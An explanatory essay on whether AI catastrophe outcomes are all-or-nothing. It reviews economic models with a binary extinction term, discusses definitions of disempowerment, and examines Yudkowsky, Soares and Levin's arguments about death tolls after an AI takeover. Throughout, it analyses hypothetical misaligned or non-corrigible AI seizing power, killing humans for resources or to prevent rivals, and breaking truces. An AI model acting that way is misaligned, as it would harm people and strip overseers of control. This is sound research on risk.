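# Are AI Catastrophe Outcomes All or Nothing? The Case For and Against a Binary Extinction Term

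## What it means for outcomes to cluster at survival or extinction

Artificial intelligence may greatly speed up economic growth, but many of the people who build it think it could also end in catastrophe. Economists who weigh these prospects against each other usually model only two outcomes: humanity survives with everything of value intact, or humanity goes extinct and nothing of value is left. A single probability sets how likely each outcome is. This part of the model is a *binary extinction term*. It is a simplification, since a disaster can kill some people and spare others. Its defenders reply that very powerful AI would leave the world either fine or dead, with little in between. Whether they are right depends on what such AI would do and on what "fine" and "dead" measure.

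A government planner who hears that AI carries a "10% chance of catastrophe" can't calculate the expected death toll without knowing what "catastrophe" means. If it means that everyone dies, the expected toll is 800 million, since about 8 billion people are alive. If it means a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the expected toll is 80 million, and medical stockpiles and recovery plans become worth paying for because there would be survivors to use them. If it means that people lose control of their future to machines but go on living, the expected toll may be zero.

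Real estimates have the same problem. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. Scribner adds that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said in September 2026 that 10% was a reasonable estimate for human extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The two figures overlap, but they may not be about the same event. (Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".)

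### The outcomes people have in mind

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Most worry about it starts from *misalignment*, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment comes in degrees. A partially misaligned system still gives some weight to what humans want, so it might override their wishes but keep them alive.

An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adds that no group of humans controls the AIs, and that the AIs did not get their power by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the bargain. This definition does not require anyone to die, but survivors would suffer *disempowerment*, the permanent loss of control over their future.

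Humans could also be disempowered without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state bit by bit, because individuals and institutions follow their local incentives and hand more over to AI.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two difficulties with treating human extinction as the catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe won't support life forever, so the catastrophe must be *premature* extinction. And if humans gave way to successors who were just as intelligent and capable of a good life, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Greaves therefore settles on the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

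Much of what worries people falls short of extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic could permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence. A totalitarian regime armed with new technology could take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Greaves counts these outcomes as similarly bad to extinction, which is why writers on the subject use a wider term, *existential catastrophe*, for either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One of the definitions Greaves considers is the loss of "a large fraction of the value of the future of humanity". Nobody seems to have settled how large that fraction must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for a report on loss of control over AI. They looked for a numerical threshold for existential catastrophe and did not find one.

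### Two peaks, a wide spread and a long tail

The claim that outcomes cluster is a claim about the shape of a probability distribution. Call the share of something valuable that a catastrophe destroys its *severity*, running from 0 (nothing lost) to 1 (everything lost). A distribution of severity is *bimodal* if it has two separate peaks with little probability between them. Here are three invented distributions, each spread over 100 equally likely futures:

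| Severity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | 89 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Wide, with one peak | 9 | 21 | 40 | 21 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Long tail | 73 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |

Only the top row is bimodal. Total loss is just as likely in the middle row, but most futures there are partial disasters. Severity is also very uncertain in that row, so having no idea how bad the outcome would be is not an argument for clustering. In the bottom row, as one would expect of earthquakes, small losses are common and each step up in severity is rarer than the last. Its average severity equals the top row's, but its chance of total loss is one-ninth as large.

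So a planner can't tell which row applies from either the chance of the worst case or the average loss. A binary extinction term set at 10% closely describes the top row. For the bottom row, it gives the right average but misdescribes nearly every bad future.

A two-peaked forecast is common among people who worry about AI. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* gives a deliberately simplified version of the story told on the web forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place. Someone builds an incredibly powerful AI. If nobody has solved alignment by then, all humans die at once; otherwise, the result is close to utopia. The resulting probability curve has one peak near 0% of the value the future could have and another near 100%. The essay rejects this forecast in favor of a single spread-out curve, mainly because its author expects the future to remain a compromise among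 many parties, as the present is.

### Three scales of loss

Both of those curves show the *value of the future*. A curve of how many people die could look quite different, and so could a curve of how well the survivors live. These are three scales, and a claim about severity means little until it comes with one of them:

- **Death toll**: the share of people alive at the time whom the catastrophe kills.
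- **Living standards of survivors**: how much worse off the people who remain are.
- **Long-run value of the future**: how much is lost of everything that could have gone well from now on.

The last is the hardest to pin down. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* writes the total value of the future as a sum over time, in effect

$$V = \int_0^T v(t)\,dt$$

where $T$ is the time until extinction and $v(t)$ is how good the world is at time $t$. Extinction destroys value by making $T$ short. Disempowerment can leave $T$ as long as ever and do its damage through $v(t)$, by holding the world far below what it might have been for as long as it lasts. To turn $V$ into a severity, one can follow Greaves, who takes the value of humanity's future to be whatever would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct today. Immediate extinction then scores 1 by construction. A future full of suffering could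 score worse than 1, and a scale that stops at 1 has no room for it.

The following table places six outcomes on the three scales. In the misuse disaster, people use AI to do deliberate harm, for instance with an engineered virus. The death tolls follow from how the outcomes are described, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Outcome | Death toll | Living standards of survivors | Long-run value of the future |
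|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | 0 | 0 | near 0 |
| Misuse disaster killing 1% | 0.01 | small loss, for some years | near 0 if the world recovers |
| Failed takeover killing 10% | 0.10 | large loss, for some years | near 0 if the world recovers |
| Takeover with most people alive | below 0.5 | anything from 0 to near 1 | probably near 1 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0 or close to it | anything from 0 to near 1 | possibly near 1 |
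| Extinction | 1 | no survivors to measure | 1 |

Whether gradual disempowerment is grouped with prosperity or extinction depends on what is measured. It belongs with prosperity when measured by deaths, and may belong there when measured by living standards. *quick polls on agi doom*, a small survey on a forum for effective altruists, includes a scenario in which AI takes control without bloodshed and keeps humans from settling space, while human welfare rises rapidly. In long-run value, the same future may be close to extinction, because it permanently rules out nearly everything humanity might have become.

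The same set of futures can therefore be bimodal on one scale and not on another. Suppose again that there are 100 futures, with 60 of prosperity, 10 misuse disasters, 5 failed takeovers, 4 successful takeovers that kill 30% of people, 20 of gradual disempowerment, and 1 extinction. Measured by deaths, the distribution has a long tail, with 90 futures losing 1% of people or fewer, 5 losing 10%, 4 losing 30%, and 1 losing everyone. If disempowerment forfeits nearly all long-run value, the distribution of value is bimodal, because 75 futures lose almost none of it, 25 lose almost all of it, and none fall in between. Someone who says that outcomes cluster and someone who denies it could both accept these numbers, yet one could honestly put the "chance of catastrophe" at 1% and the other at 25%.

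Deaths can also have two peaks when long-run value does not. Suppose AI would kill either nobody or everybody, but a surviving humanity could end up with most of the future, half of it, or a tenth. Long-run value would then be spread out. MacAskill and Assadi's *Dichotomy*, the claim that the long-run value of the future is very strongly bimodal whatever we do, is therefore separate from the claim that AI will kill everyone or no one, and evidence for one need not support the other.

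Outcomes described as "fine" can also include large disasters. A misuse disaster that killed 1% of people, or about 80 million, would appear at 0.01 on a scale where 1 is extinction. On a graph of ordinary size, that is well inside the peak at survival.

### Where a living but powerless humanity belongs

The "possibly" in the disempowerment row reflects moral disagreement as much as factual disagreement. Barnard's *Taboo P(doom)* describes an extreme case in which humanity fails to capture 99.99% of the future's value, as a total utilitarian would count it, yet everyone who is ever born lives a very good life. Total utilitarians add up the welfare of everyone who will ever exist, so they see the absence of trillions of possible happy people as an immense loss. On other views, failing to create a happy person wrongs no one, or is at least far less serious than killing someone who exists, so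 Barnard's future is close to fine. Greaves similarly notes that some theories of population ethics leave the badness of extinction itself in doubt. Putting extinction at the far end of the long-run scale therefore depends on a contested moral view.

The long-run loss also depends on what the AI is like. If the systems that took over were conscious and lived well, or filled the universe with beings who did, much of the future's value might remain despite the loss of human control, perhaps even if all humans died. In that case, the fraction of people killed would be 1, but the fraction of long-run value lost would be well below 1.

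The discussion thread *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom* centers on a case in which AI leaves humanity the Solar System and keeps the rest of the reachable universe, some 4 billion galaxies. Several participants thought it absurd to put this in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. Others replied that the category is meant to include the futures in which humanity falls far short of its potential. The original post concluded that a 20% chance of "doom" is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe, if humans live on with very little in most of the expected futures. In *quick polls on agi doom*, 21 people answered a question about the mildest outcome they would call doom, and about 80% of them left disempowerment out. That is a tiny sample from one forum, but it suggests that even people who follow the subject closely do not share a definition of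 doom.

The choice of scale can also create or hide clusters. Stix and colleagues found 12 scenarios of lost control concrete enough to estimate in dollars, and plotted them by estimated economic damage, from \$30 billion to \$550 trillion. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. Their axis is logarithmic, meaning each equal step multiplies the damage, so a \$30 billion accident lands at about 71 out of 100. On an ordinary dollar axis with the same top, that accident would land at 0.005, and a trillion-dollar disaster would still be below 0.2. The same scenarios that form a gradient on the logarithmic axis would therefore include a cluster of smaller disasters near zero on the ordinary one. The number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is on either axis. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction is unusually easy to estimate in dollars, which may have inflated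 its share, and they left out disempowerment as too uncertain.

In September 2026, news coverage of AI risk blurred the line between extinction and other catastrophes. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI "could kill us all", Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, set this estimate beside a statement by another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which describes disempowerment and might or might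 not involve deaths.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes count as "similarly bad" in Marks's phrase. Benthall thinks domination by AI puts something different at risk than extinction does. Hardly anything short of extinction comes close to it in deaths, but many outcomes might come close in their effect on the long-run value of the future, including some in which nobody dies.

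## How growth models treat AI catastrophe as all or nothing

Economists who study this gamble have mostly set aside the question of which outcomes are as bad as extinction. In their models every catastrophe has the same value, zero, and they ask how large a chance of it people should accept in return for faster growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, set the pattern that later papers follow. (A journal published the paper in 2024, so other authors often cite it under that year.)

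### Trading growth against extinction

In Jones's first model, a planner acting for everyone decides how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption per person at a rate $g$, but also brings a chance $\delta$ that everyone dies. If humanity is still alive after $T$ years, the planner switches the AI off, and people go on consuming at the level they have reached. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Expected welfare is then

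$$EU = e^{-\delta T} \cdot \frac{N}{\rho}\, u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

where $e^{-\delta T}$ is the probability of survival, $N$ is the number of people, $c_0$ is today's consumption, and $\rho$ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The function $u$ gives the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year at a given level of consumption. There is no term for the futures in which humanity dies, because Jones sets utility after death to zero. This is the binary extinction term in its plainest form.

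Setting the value of death to zero does not by itself affect the decision, which depends only on the difference in value between life and death. Jones estimates that difference from the American practice of valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at roughly \$10 million. That comes to \$250,000 per year of life, or about six times the average person's annual consumption of \$40,000. This multiple rises as people get richer, and the planner should keep the AI running until the multiple reaches $g/\delta$.

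Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. (Jones says that the risk figures are "completely made up".) The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Jones uses a standard utility function,

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

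in which $\gamma$ is *relative risk aversion*, the parameter that sets how fast extra consumption loses value, and $\bar{u}$ is a constant that makes life better than death. At $\gamma = 1$ the function becomes $\bar{u} + \log c$, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility.

With log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the planner turns the AI off. That takes 40 years, and by then the total chance of extinction is about one in three. At a risk aversion of 2, consumption only has to rise 57%, so the planner turns the AI off after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. At a risk aversion of 3, the AI runs for less than two and a half years and the total risk is 2%. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, the planner never turns the AI on in any of these cases, because $g/\delta$ is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6.

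### Why a ceiling on utility lowers the acceptable risk

Jones's second model does without a guess about annual risk and asks for the largest one-time risk worth taking. AI either kills everyone at once, with probability $p$, or raises growth for good. If $W_0$ is welfare without AI and $W_{AI}$ is welfare with AI that works, the planner adopts it when $(1-p)W_{AI}$ is greater than $W_0$. The cutoff is therefore

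$$p^* = 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_{AI}}$$

With 10% growth under AI and 2% without it, the planner accepts up to a 35% chance of extinction if utility is very close to logarithmic. This cutoff falls to 4.9% at a risk aversion of 2, and to 1.9% at 3.

The cutoff falls so far because, when risk aversion is above 1, utility $u$ can't rise above a ceiling $\bar{u}$, however much people consume. At a risk aversion of 2, with today's consumption set to 1, Jones's value of life implies a ceiling of 7 and a utility today of 6, so infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than today. Total discounted welfare is 325 without AI and about 342 with it, so the planner stands to gain 17 or lose 325. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich tomorrow would raise the gain only to 25 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

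The table gives Jones's cutoffs for three versions of what a successful AI might bring.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, utility has no upper bound, so a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1, the value that logarithmic utility implies.

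The last column assumes that AI also cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The ceiling limits how good a year can be but not how many years people live, so the planner will accept much more risk. Giving more weight to the distant future strengthens whichever effect is larger. At a risk aversion of 2, a much lower discount rate lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

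Later work has kept the extinction term and changed the assumptions around it. Jones's first model has no growth once the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In the case that changes most, this shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also lets the planner wait six months for safety research, which lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the value of the future by up to 3.3% when risk aversion is low and the planner is patient or the research goes well. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth is larger than the gain in safety.

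### Paying to make extinction less likely

The same term appears in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, where the AI is coming anyway and people can spend money to make it safer. Someone with income $y$ spends $x$ on safety now and consumes the rest. Their welfare is

$$u(y - x) + \bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)\,\beta V$$

where $p(x)$ is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises, $V$ is the value of the rest of their life, and $\beta$ discounts it. As before, survival delivers all of $V$ and extinction none of it.

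In the main case, the risk over the next decade is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Since these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, letting the initial risk vary between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

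These figures include only the lives of people alive now. At \$10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. The calculation would be much the same for a disaster certain to kill 1% of people, and Jones starts from a disaster of that kind, Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to the pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and Jones proposes to treat AI risk "just like we modeled mortality in the Covid-19 pandemic". One of the dangers that motivate the paper is a virus built by terrorists with the help of AI, but in the model such a virus can only kill everyone or no one.

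### Four steps to doom

Jones takes the probability of extinction as given. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, build it from a tree with four forks. The tree starts with *transformative AI*, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, and has these probabilities:

- $p_1$, that transformative AI arrives within the period considered;
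- $p_2$, that it then takes over, so that humans can no longer interfere with the most important decisions;
- $p_3$, that an AI which has taken over is misaligned from the start;
- $p_4$, that an AI which starts out aligned is not *corrigible*, meaning that it fails to correct its goals when circumstances change or people learn that the goals were flawed.

Doom can come through immediate misalignment or through a later failure to correct course. After a takeover, humanity escapes both only if the AI is aligned and also corrigible, so the formula for doom comes to

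$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \bigl[1 - (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\bigr]$$

Someone with no idea about any of the four probabilities might set each at 50%, which gives a 19% chance of doom. There are three ways to avoid it. If transformative AI never arrives, life goes on much as before. If it arrives but doesn't take over, growth is somewhat faster. If it takes over and is both aligned and corrigible, the result is what Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", in which the economy grows perhaps 20–30% a year.

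Forecasters with similar chances of doom can therefore have very different hopes. In the 50% case, the chance of cornucopia is only 6%. Growiec and Prettner give another illustration in which transformative AI is certain to arrive, takes over with a probability of 80%, and then fails at each remaining fork with a probability of only 10%. Doom comes out at 15%, not far from 19%, but the chance of cornucopia is 65%. (They stress that all such inputs are their own guesses, since nobody seems to have asked experts for the four probabilities separately.)

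In their tree, Growiec and Prettner assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. They reason that humans make decisions more slowly than machines, so keeping people in charge would hold back the whole economy. Their planner must therefore choose between safe but ordinary growth and a gamble on much faster growth under AI rule.

### How much risk their planner tolerates

To find the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, Growiec and Prettner compare $W_0$, the welfare from growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover, with $(1-p)W_A$, where $W_A$ is welfare in cornucopia. This is Jones's comparison again, with a more spectacular prize. At 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner tolerates a risk of about 45% with log utility, 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5, and 0.001% at 2. (One passage in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table lists it as a probability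 of 0.0028, and the later discussion has 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer the middle value of risk aversion and conclude that a planner should avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe. Even with log utility, which makes the planner much more willing to take risks, they find that giving up 87.5% of consumption every year would be worthwhile if it removed a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

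At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk and Growiec and Prettner's accepts 0.001%, although both models use the same cutoff formula and their AI brings faster growth than his. Most of the gap comes from how close each model sets today's utility to its maximum. Jones sets it at six-sevenths of the maximum, to match the observed value of life. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a consumption level of 1, which they say can be read as bare subsistence. Working backwards from any of the three tolerances above gives a starting consumption of about 47,000 on that scale. If that figure is in dollars per year, subsistence costs one dollar a year. With that starting consumption and a risk aversion of 2, people today already have 99.998% of the maximum, so even explosive growth could barely raise their utility.

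If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as Jones estimates, the same formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 8% at a risk aversion of 2 and about 16% at 1.5. The conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on this choice of scale and isn't explained by the binary extinction term.

Growiec and Prettner do allow extinction to come late. In their main case, the planner would accept an AI certain to end humanity if it took at least 196 years to do so. They also consider a danger that rises slowly as the economy grows. These versions change the date of the catastrophe but not its severity, because everyone still dies at once.

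### What the tree leaves out

Growiec and Prettner define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", and their welfare formulas give everyone zero utility from the moment of doom. The formulas therefore treat a world of comfortable but powerless people the same as a world without people. This may be defensible if the measure is long-run value, because disempowerment could forfeit nearly all of it. But the formulas add up utility from consumption, which is closer to a measure of living standards, and disempowerment might lower those only a little.

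In the other branch of the tree, AI doesn't take over and poses no existential risk, and growth continues smoothly. A failed takeover attempt that killed a tenth of humanity would fall in this branch, with none of its deaths counted. Growiec and Prettner say they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and infer that the total risk from AI must be higher than their analysis allows. That is true, but many such disasters would leave most people alive, so raising the probability of doom would be a poor way to account for them.

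Growiec and Prettner describe two intermediate outcomes but don't estimate welfare separately for either. In the first, an AI that runs the whole economy might stop working, leaving people to rebuild through their own physical and mental work, perhaps with primitive technology and amid violent conflict. They say this may or may not be an existential threat. They also warn that an AI whose only goal was average wellbeing might keep the population small, by means ranging from birth control to killing.

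### The reasons given for two outcomes

Jones presents the models as a way to see which economic forces matter, not to get exact answers, and does not separately justify having only two outcomes. Growiec and Prettner say they limited their design to keep the framework tractable, meaning simple enough to solve, but the limits they list concern growth rates, preferences and discounting, not the two-outcome form. None of these papers seems to argue that extinction is so much worse than lesser disasters that the lesser ones can be ignored.

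Growiec and Prettner have a reason to expect extinction once a misaligned AI is in charge. In their equations, the AI divides the economy's output between what it values and everything else. If the AI places no value on something people need, such as fresh water or breathable air, providing it would only leave less output for what the AI does value, so the AI provides none. This result depends on that value being exactly zero. With the same utility function, an AI that cared even slightly about human needs would leave some resources for them, though not necessarily enough to live on.

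The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the two-outcome form to reach a much bolder conclusion. Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, and asks how superintelligence would change their life expectancy. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would mean living for around 1,400 more years. If launching it carries a chance $x$ of "immediate universal death", life expectancy goes up when

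$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom presents this as a simple starting point and goes on to add discounting, diminishing returns to longer life, and the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. A failed launch still kills everyone in those versions.

In a footnote, Bostrom allows a broader reading in which $x$ is the expected fraction of people who die. The arithmetic is the same, but the limit of 97% would then also cover a launch certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Jones similarly notes that the planner in the growth models treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones adds that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that taking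 this seriously could lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom also separates the chance of extinction from the chance that superintelligence is misaligned. He writes that a misaligned superintelligence is far from certain to kill everyone. If enough people survived, the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97% and plausibly as high as 100%.

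## The argument that superintelligence would kill almost no one or everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect far fewer survivors than Bostrom does. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and they wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that the title isn't a claim of certainty and compare it to shouting "you'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a miracle cure is technically possible. But they think it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" than that it keeps people alive.

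### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no survivors

They argue that an AI could kill people without hating them, because an AI with almost any ambitious goal could make use of more energy and raw materials, including those that keep people alive. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about humans and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

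One reply is that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so an AI could get nearly everything it wanted elsewhere. Soares answers in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI can harvest both the sun and the Earth's living things. He adds that the AI would have another motive to kill people, because those who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Killing them is probably easier than securing everything the AI owns against whatever they build next.

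These motives don't lead to the same death toll. To prevent a rival, an AI only has to stop the people who could build one, and a few million survivors without chip factories could not. The use of resources is what threatens everyone, because all humans depend on the same atmosphere and the same sunlight. That part of the argument assumes that the AI gives human survival almost no weight, or the wrong kind of weight. (Yudkowsky and Soares defend the assumption in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they call caring about people in the right way a narrow target.)

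"Superintelligences don't give warning shots," according to *Will there be warning shots?*, which rejects the idea that a system "a tenth of the way to superintelligence destroys a tenth of the planet". *Will there be warning shots?* argues by analogy that primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. On this view, an AI below some threshold of ability can't defeat humanity, and an AI above it doesn't make the clumsy mistakes that would let people shut it down at the last second. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a long war either. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he predicts that a smarter and uncaring entity would find ways to "kill us quickly and reliably".

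The moon comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can do a tenth of a moon landing but a weapon can easily kill a tenth of a population. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this. One of their examples is a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that "decimates the population", though they say such a disaster would come from a much less capable AI. They claim that if someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, it will kill nearly everyone, not that AI disasters in general kill everyone or no one. A model that covers every kind of AI catastrophe therefore needs some further reason to leave out the smaller ones.

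### No second try

Much of their pessimism comes from the thought that humanity could not learn from a failure with superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2026) argues this in *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), using examples from engineering and war. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could fix its software by radio after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not fix the mistake.

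France had a similar experience with the Maginot Line, the fortifications it began in 1929 to stop another German invasion. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an army would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through, long enough for them to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through too fast for the French to respond, and by the time France knew what was wrong with its plan, it had already lost.

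Yudkowsky thinks AI has the same problem in a worse form, because any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that couldn't. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

Critics mostly dispute how much those safer experiments would teach. Paul Christiano, whom a reader quotes beneath the essay, expects to learn a lot about alignment from "experiments and trial and error". Yudkowsky agrees that people would learn something, but doubts that it would be enough. This disagreement affects how likely it is that everyone dies, but not whether there are outcomes between almost no one dying and everyone dying.

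The French example also shows that a defeat can be irreversible without being total. France got no second try in 1940, yet most French people survived the war, and other countries went on fighting. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that French casualties in that war, as a share of the population, were about a third of those in the First World War. So the lack of a second try is a reason to expect permanent loss of control, which could come with any number of deaths. To conclude that extinction would follow, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim about resources.

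### Levin's forecast

John Clark Levin defended the two-peaked death toll more directly in a short note on LessWrong in 2026. Levin was answering the notes by Redwood Research, which predict that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not all of them. Levin's own expectation is "sharply bimodal":

| Share of humanity killed | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 63% |
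| Between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Everyone, or all but a tiny captive remnant | 29% |

Levin adds that an AI takeover would kill around 89% of people in expectation, but doesn't show the calculation. Here is a reconstruction. Suppose that takeovers make up all of the last two rows and none of the first, which gives a 37% chance of takeover. Suppose also that the disasters in the middle row kill half of humanity on average. Then

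$$\frac{0.29 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.37} = \frac{0.33}{0.37} \approx 0.89$$

If Levin did this, the figure excludes the possibility of a takeover that kills hardly anyone. Counting 5 of the 63 percentage points as such takeovers would lower the figure to 79%. Counting half of the middle row as failed takeover attempts would raise it to 94%.

The middle row's 8% is also more significant than it first appears, because most of Levin's probability is on futures in which AI kills few people or none. Among the futures in which it kills more than 1% of people, the chance of a partial toll is 8 in 37, or more than one in five. The top row could also include disasters that kill tens of millions.

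Levin gives four reasons for the gap in the middle.

### Would people fight to the end?

In some scenarios, billions of people die as a by-product of explosive industrial growth, for example because the AI's factories overheat the planet. Levin thinks this is unlikely because people who could see that the oceans were about to boil would fight back desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

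Levin argues that an AI would accidentally kill billions of people and leave the rest alive only if its preferences were strangely balanced. It would have to care about people enough to disarm them without killing them, even if that took more resources, but too little to mind billions of deaths along the way. An AI that cared more than this would kill few people, and one that cared less would kill everyone.

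In Yudkowsky's picture, by contrast, people would be dead before they could organise any resistance. Levin's argument applies best to a weaker AI, for which human resistance is still a real problem. But people are dangerous mainly because of what they control, such as weapons, power stations and chip factories. An AI that could kill everyone could presumably seize or destroy those things instead, and survivors with hand tools would not be much of a threat. Levin replies that there are few stable situations in which survivors would be so little trouble that the AI would let them live for long. That may be right, but it depends on the AI seeing no value in keeping them alive. The argument then rests on the AI's indifference, as Yudkowsky and Soares's does, and resistance adds little to it.

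The fighting could also end in a settlement. Wars between humans usually stop long before one side is dead, because each side has something the other wants. An AI that still relied on human workers and human-run power stations would have a similar reason to settle. People could threaten to wreck its data centers, and the AI could offer to leave people alone. A truce would stop the killing at whatever point the war had reached, when the death toll might be 2% or 60% of humanity.

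The truce would be hard to maintain. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also from the book's supplement, argues that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". If so, an AI would need people less and less as it built its own factories and robots, and eventually it could break the agreement with little to lose. A settlement could keep the death toll partial for years and still end in extinction. It would be more likely to last if its terms stopped the AI from growing stronger and people could check that it complied, or if the AI had its own reason to keep its word.

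### When defences collapse

Levin next argues that complex systems such as societies compensate for damage until they no longer can, and then losses jump. Hospitals and drug factories hold down deaths in a pandemic, but deaths can rise more than tenfold if the hospitals fill up and the factories close. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but if it is defeated, massacres may follow within days. Levin expects the same pattern with a hostile superintelligence. Human defences would either catch and defeat it early or fail altogether, leaving nothing to stop it from killing everyone.

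The pattern is real, but it only explains why deaths would jump, and a jump can stop well short of 100%. Suppose a disease kills 0.5% of people when hospitals are working and 10% when they aren't. The collapse of the hospitals multiplies deaths by twenty but still leaves nine in ten people alive. Extinction would require something that keeps killing the survivors, and a hostile superintelligence, unlike a virus, might seek them out.

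It also matters whether defences would fail everywhere at once. Suppose ten regions have equal populations, and each has a 50% chance of a collapse that kills everyone in it. If all the regions must share the same fate, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that no one does. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten end the same way is only 1 in 512, and the typical death toll is around half of humanity. Each region's chance of collapse is the same in both cases, so the all-or-nothing pattern comes entirely from the link between regions.

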